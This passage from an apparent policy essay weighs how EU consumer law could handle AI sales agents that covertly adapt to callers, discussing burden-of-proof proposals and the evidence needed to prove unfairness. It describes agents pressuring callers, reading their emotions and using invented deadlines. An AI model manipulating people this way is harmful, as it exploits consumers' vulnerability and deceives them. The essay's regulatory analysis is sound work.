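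Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often covers deceptive design, but points out that the practices spread anyway while regulators had to establish unfairness case by case. Everyone who opens a page can see a pre-ticked box, but an agent that adapts to each caller may never treat two people alike, and a caller it pressures has no way to know what it said to anyone else.

DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform regulation, proposes reversing the burden of proof because unfair practices may be hidden in the architecture of a service. Traders would have to show that their designs do not exploit vulnerability. BEUC proposes a milder version, in which companies must prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. This would spare honest companies much paperwork, but it suits hidden sensing poorly because people who do not know that an agent reacted to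 their voices have little reason to complain.

If the burden of proof were fully reversed, a company would have to prove that its agent never exploits anybody, which no company can do. A small shop that rents an agent from a large vendor may also know less about it than the regulator does. It would be more realistic to ask for specific evidence, such as the signals the agent received, its instructions and the results of any tests in which the company switched off the emotion readings. If a company had run such a test and sales had not changed, the records would also help to clear it.

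The general rules remain partly enforceable even when an agent adapts covertly. Test calls can expose a crude agent, and an invented deadline is illegal no matter how the agent chose when to use it. The rules are weakest when every statement is true and the unfairness lies in who hears it and when. Proving that kind of unfairness requires the company's internal records, which neither a better definition of manipulation nor a higher fine would produce.
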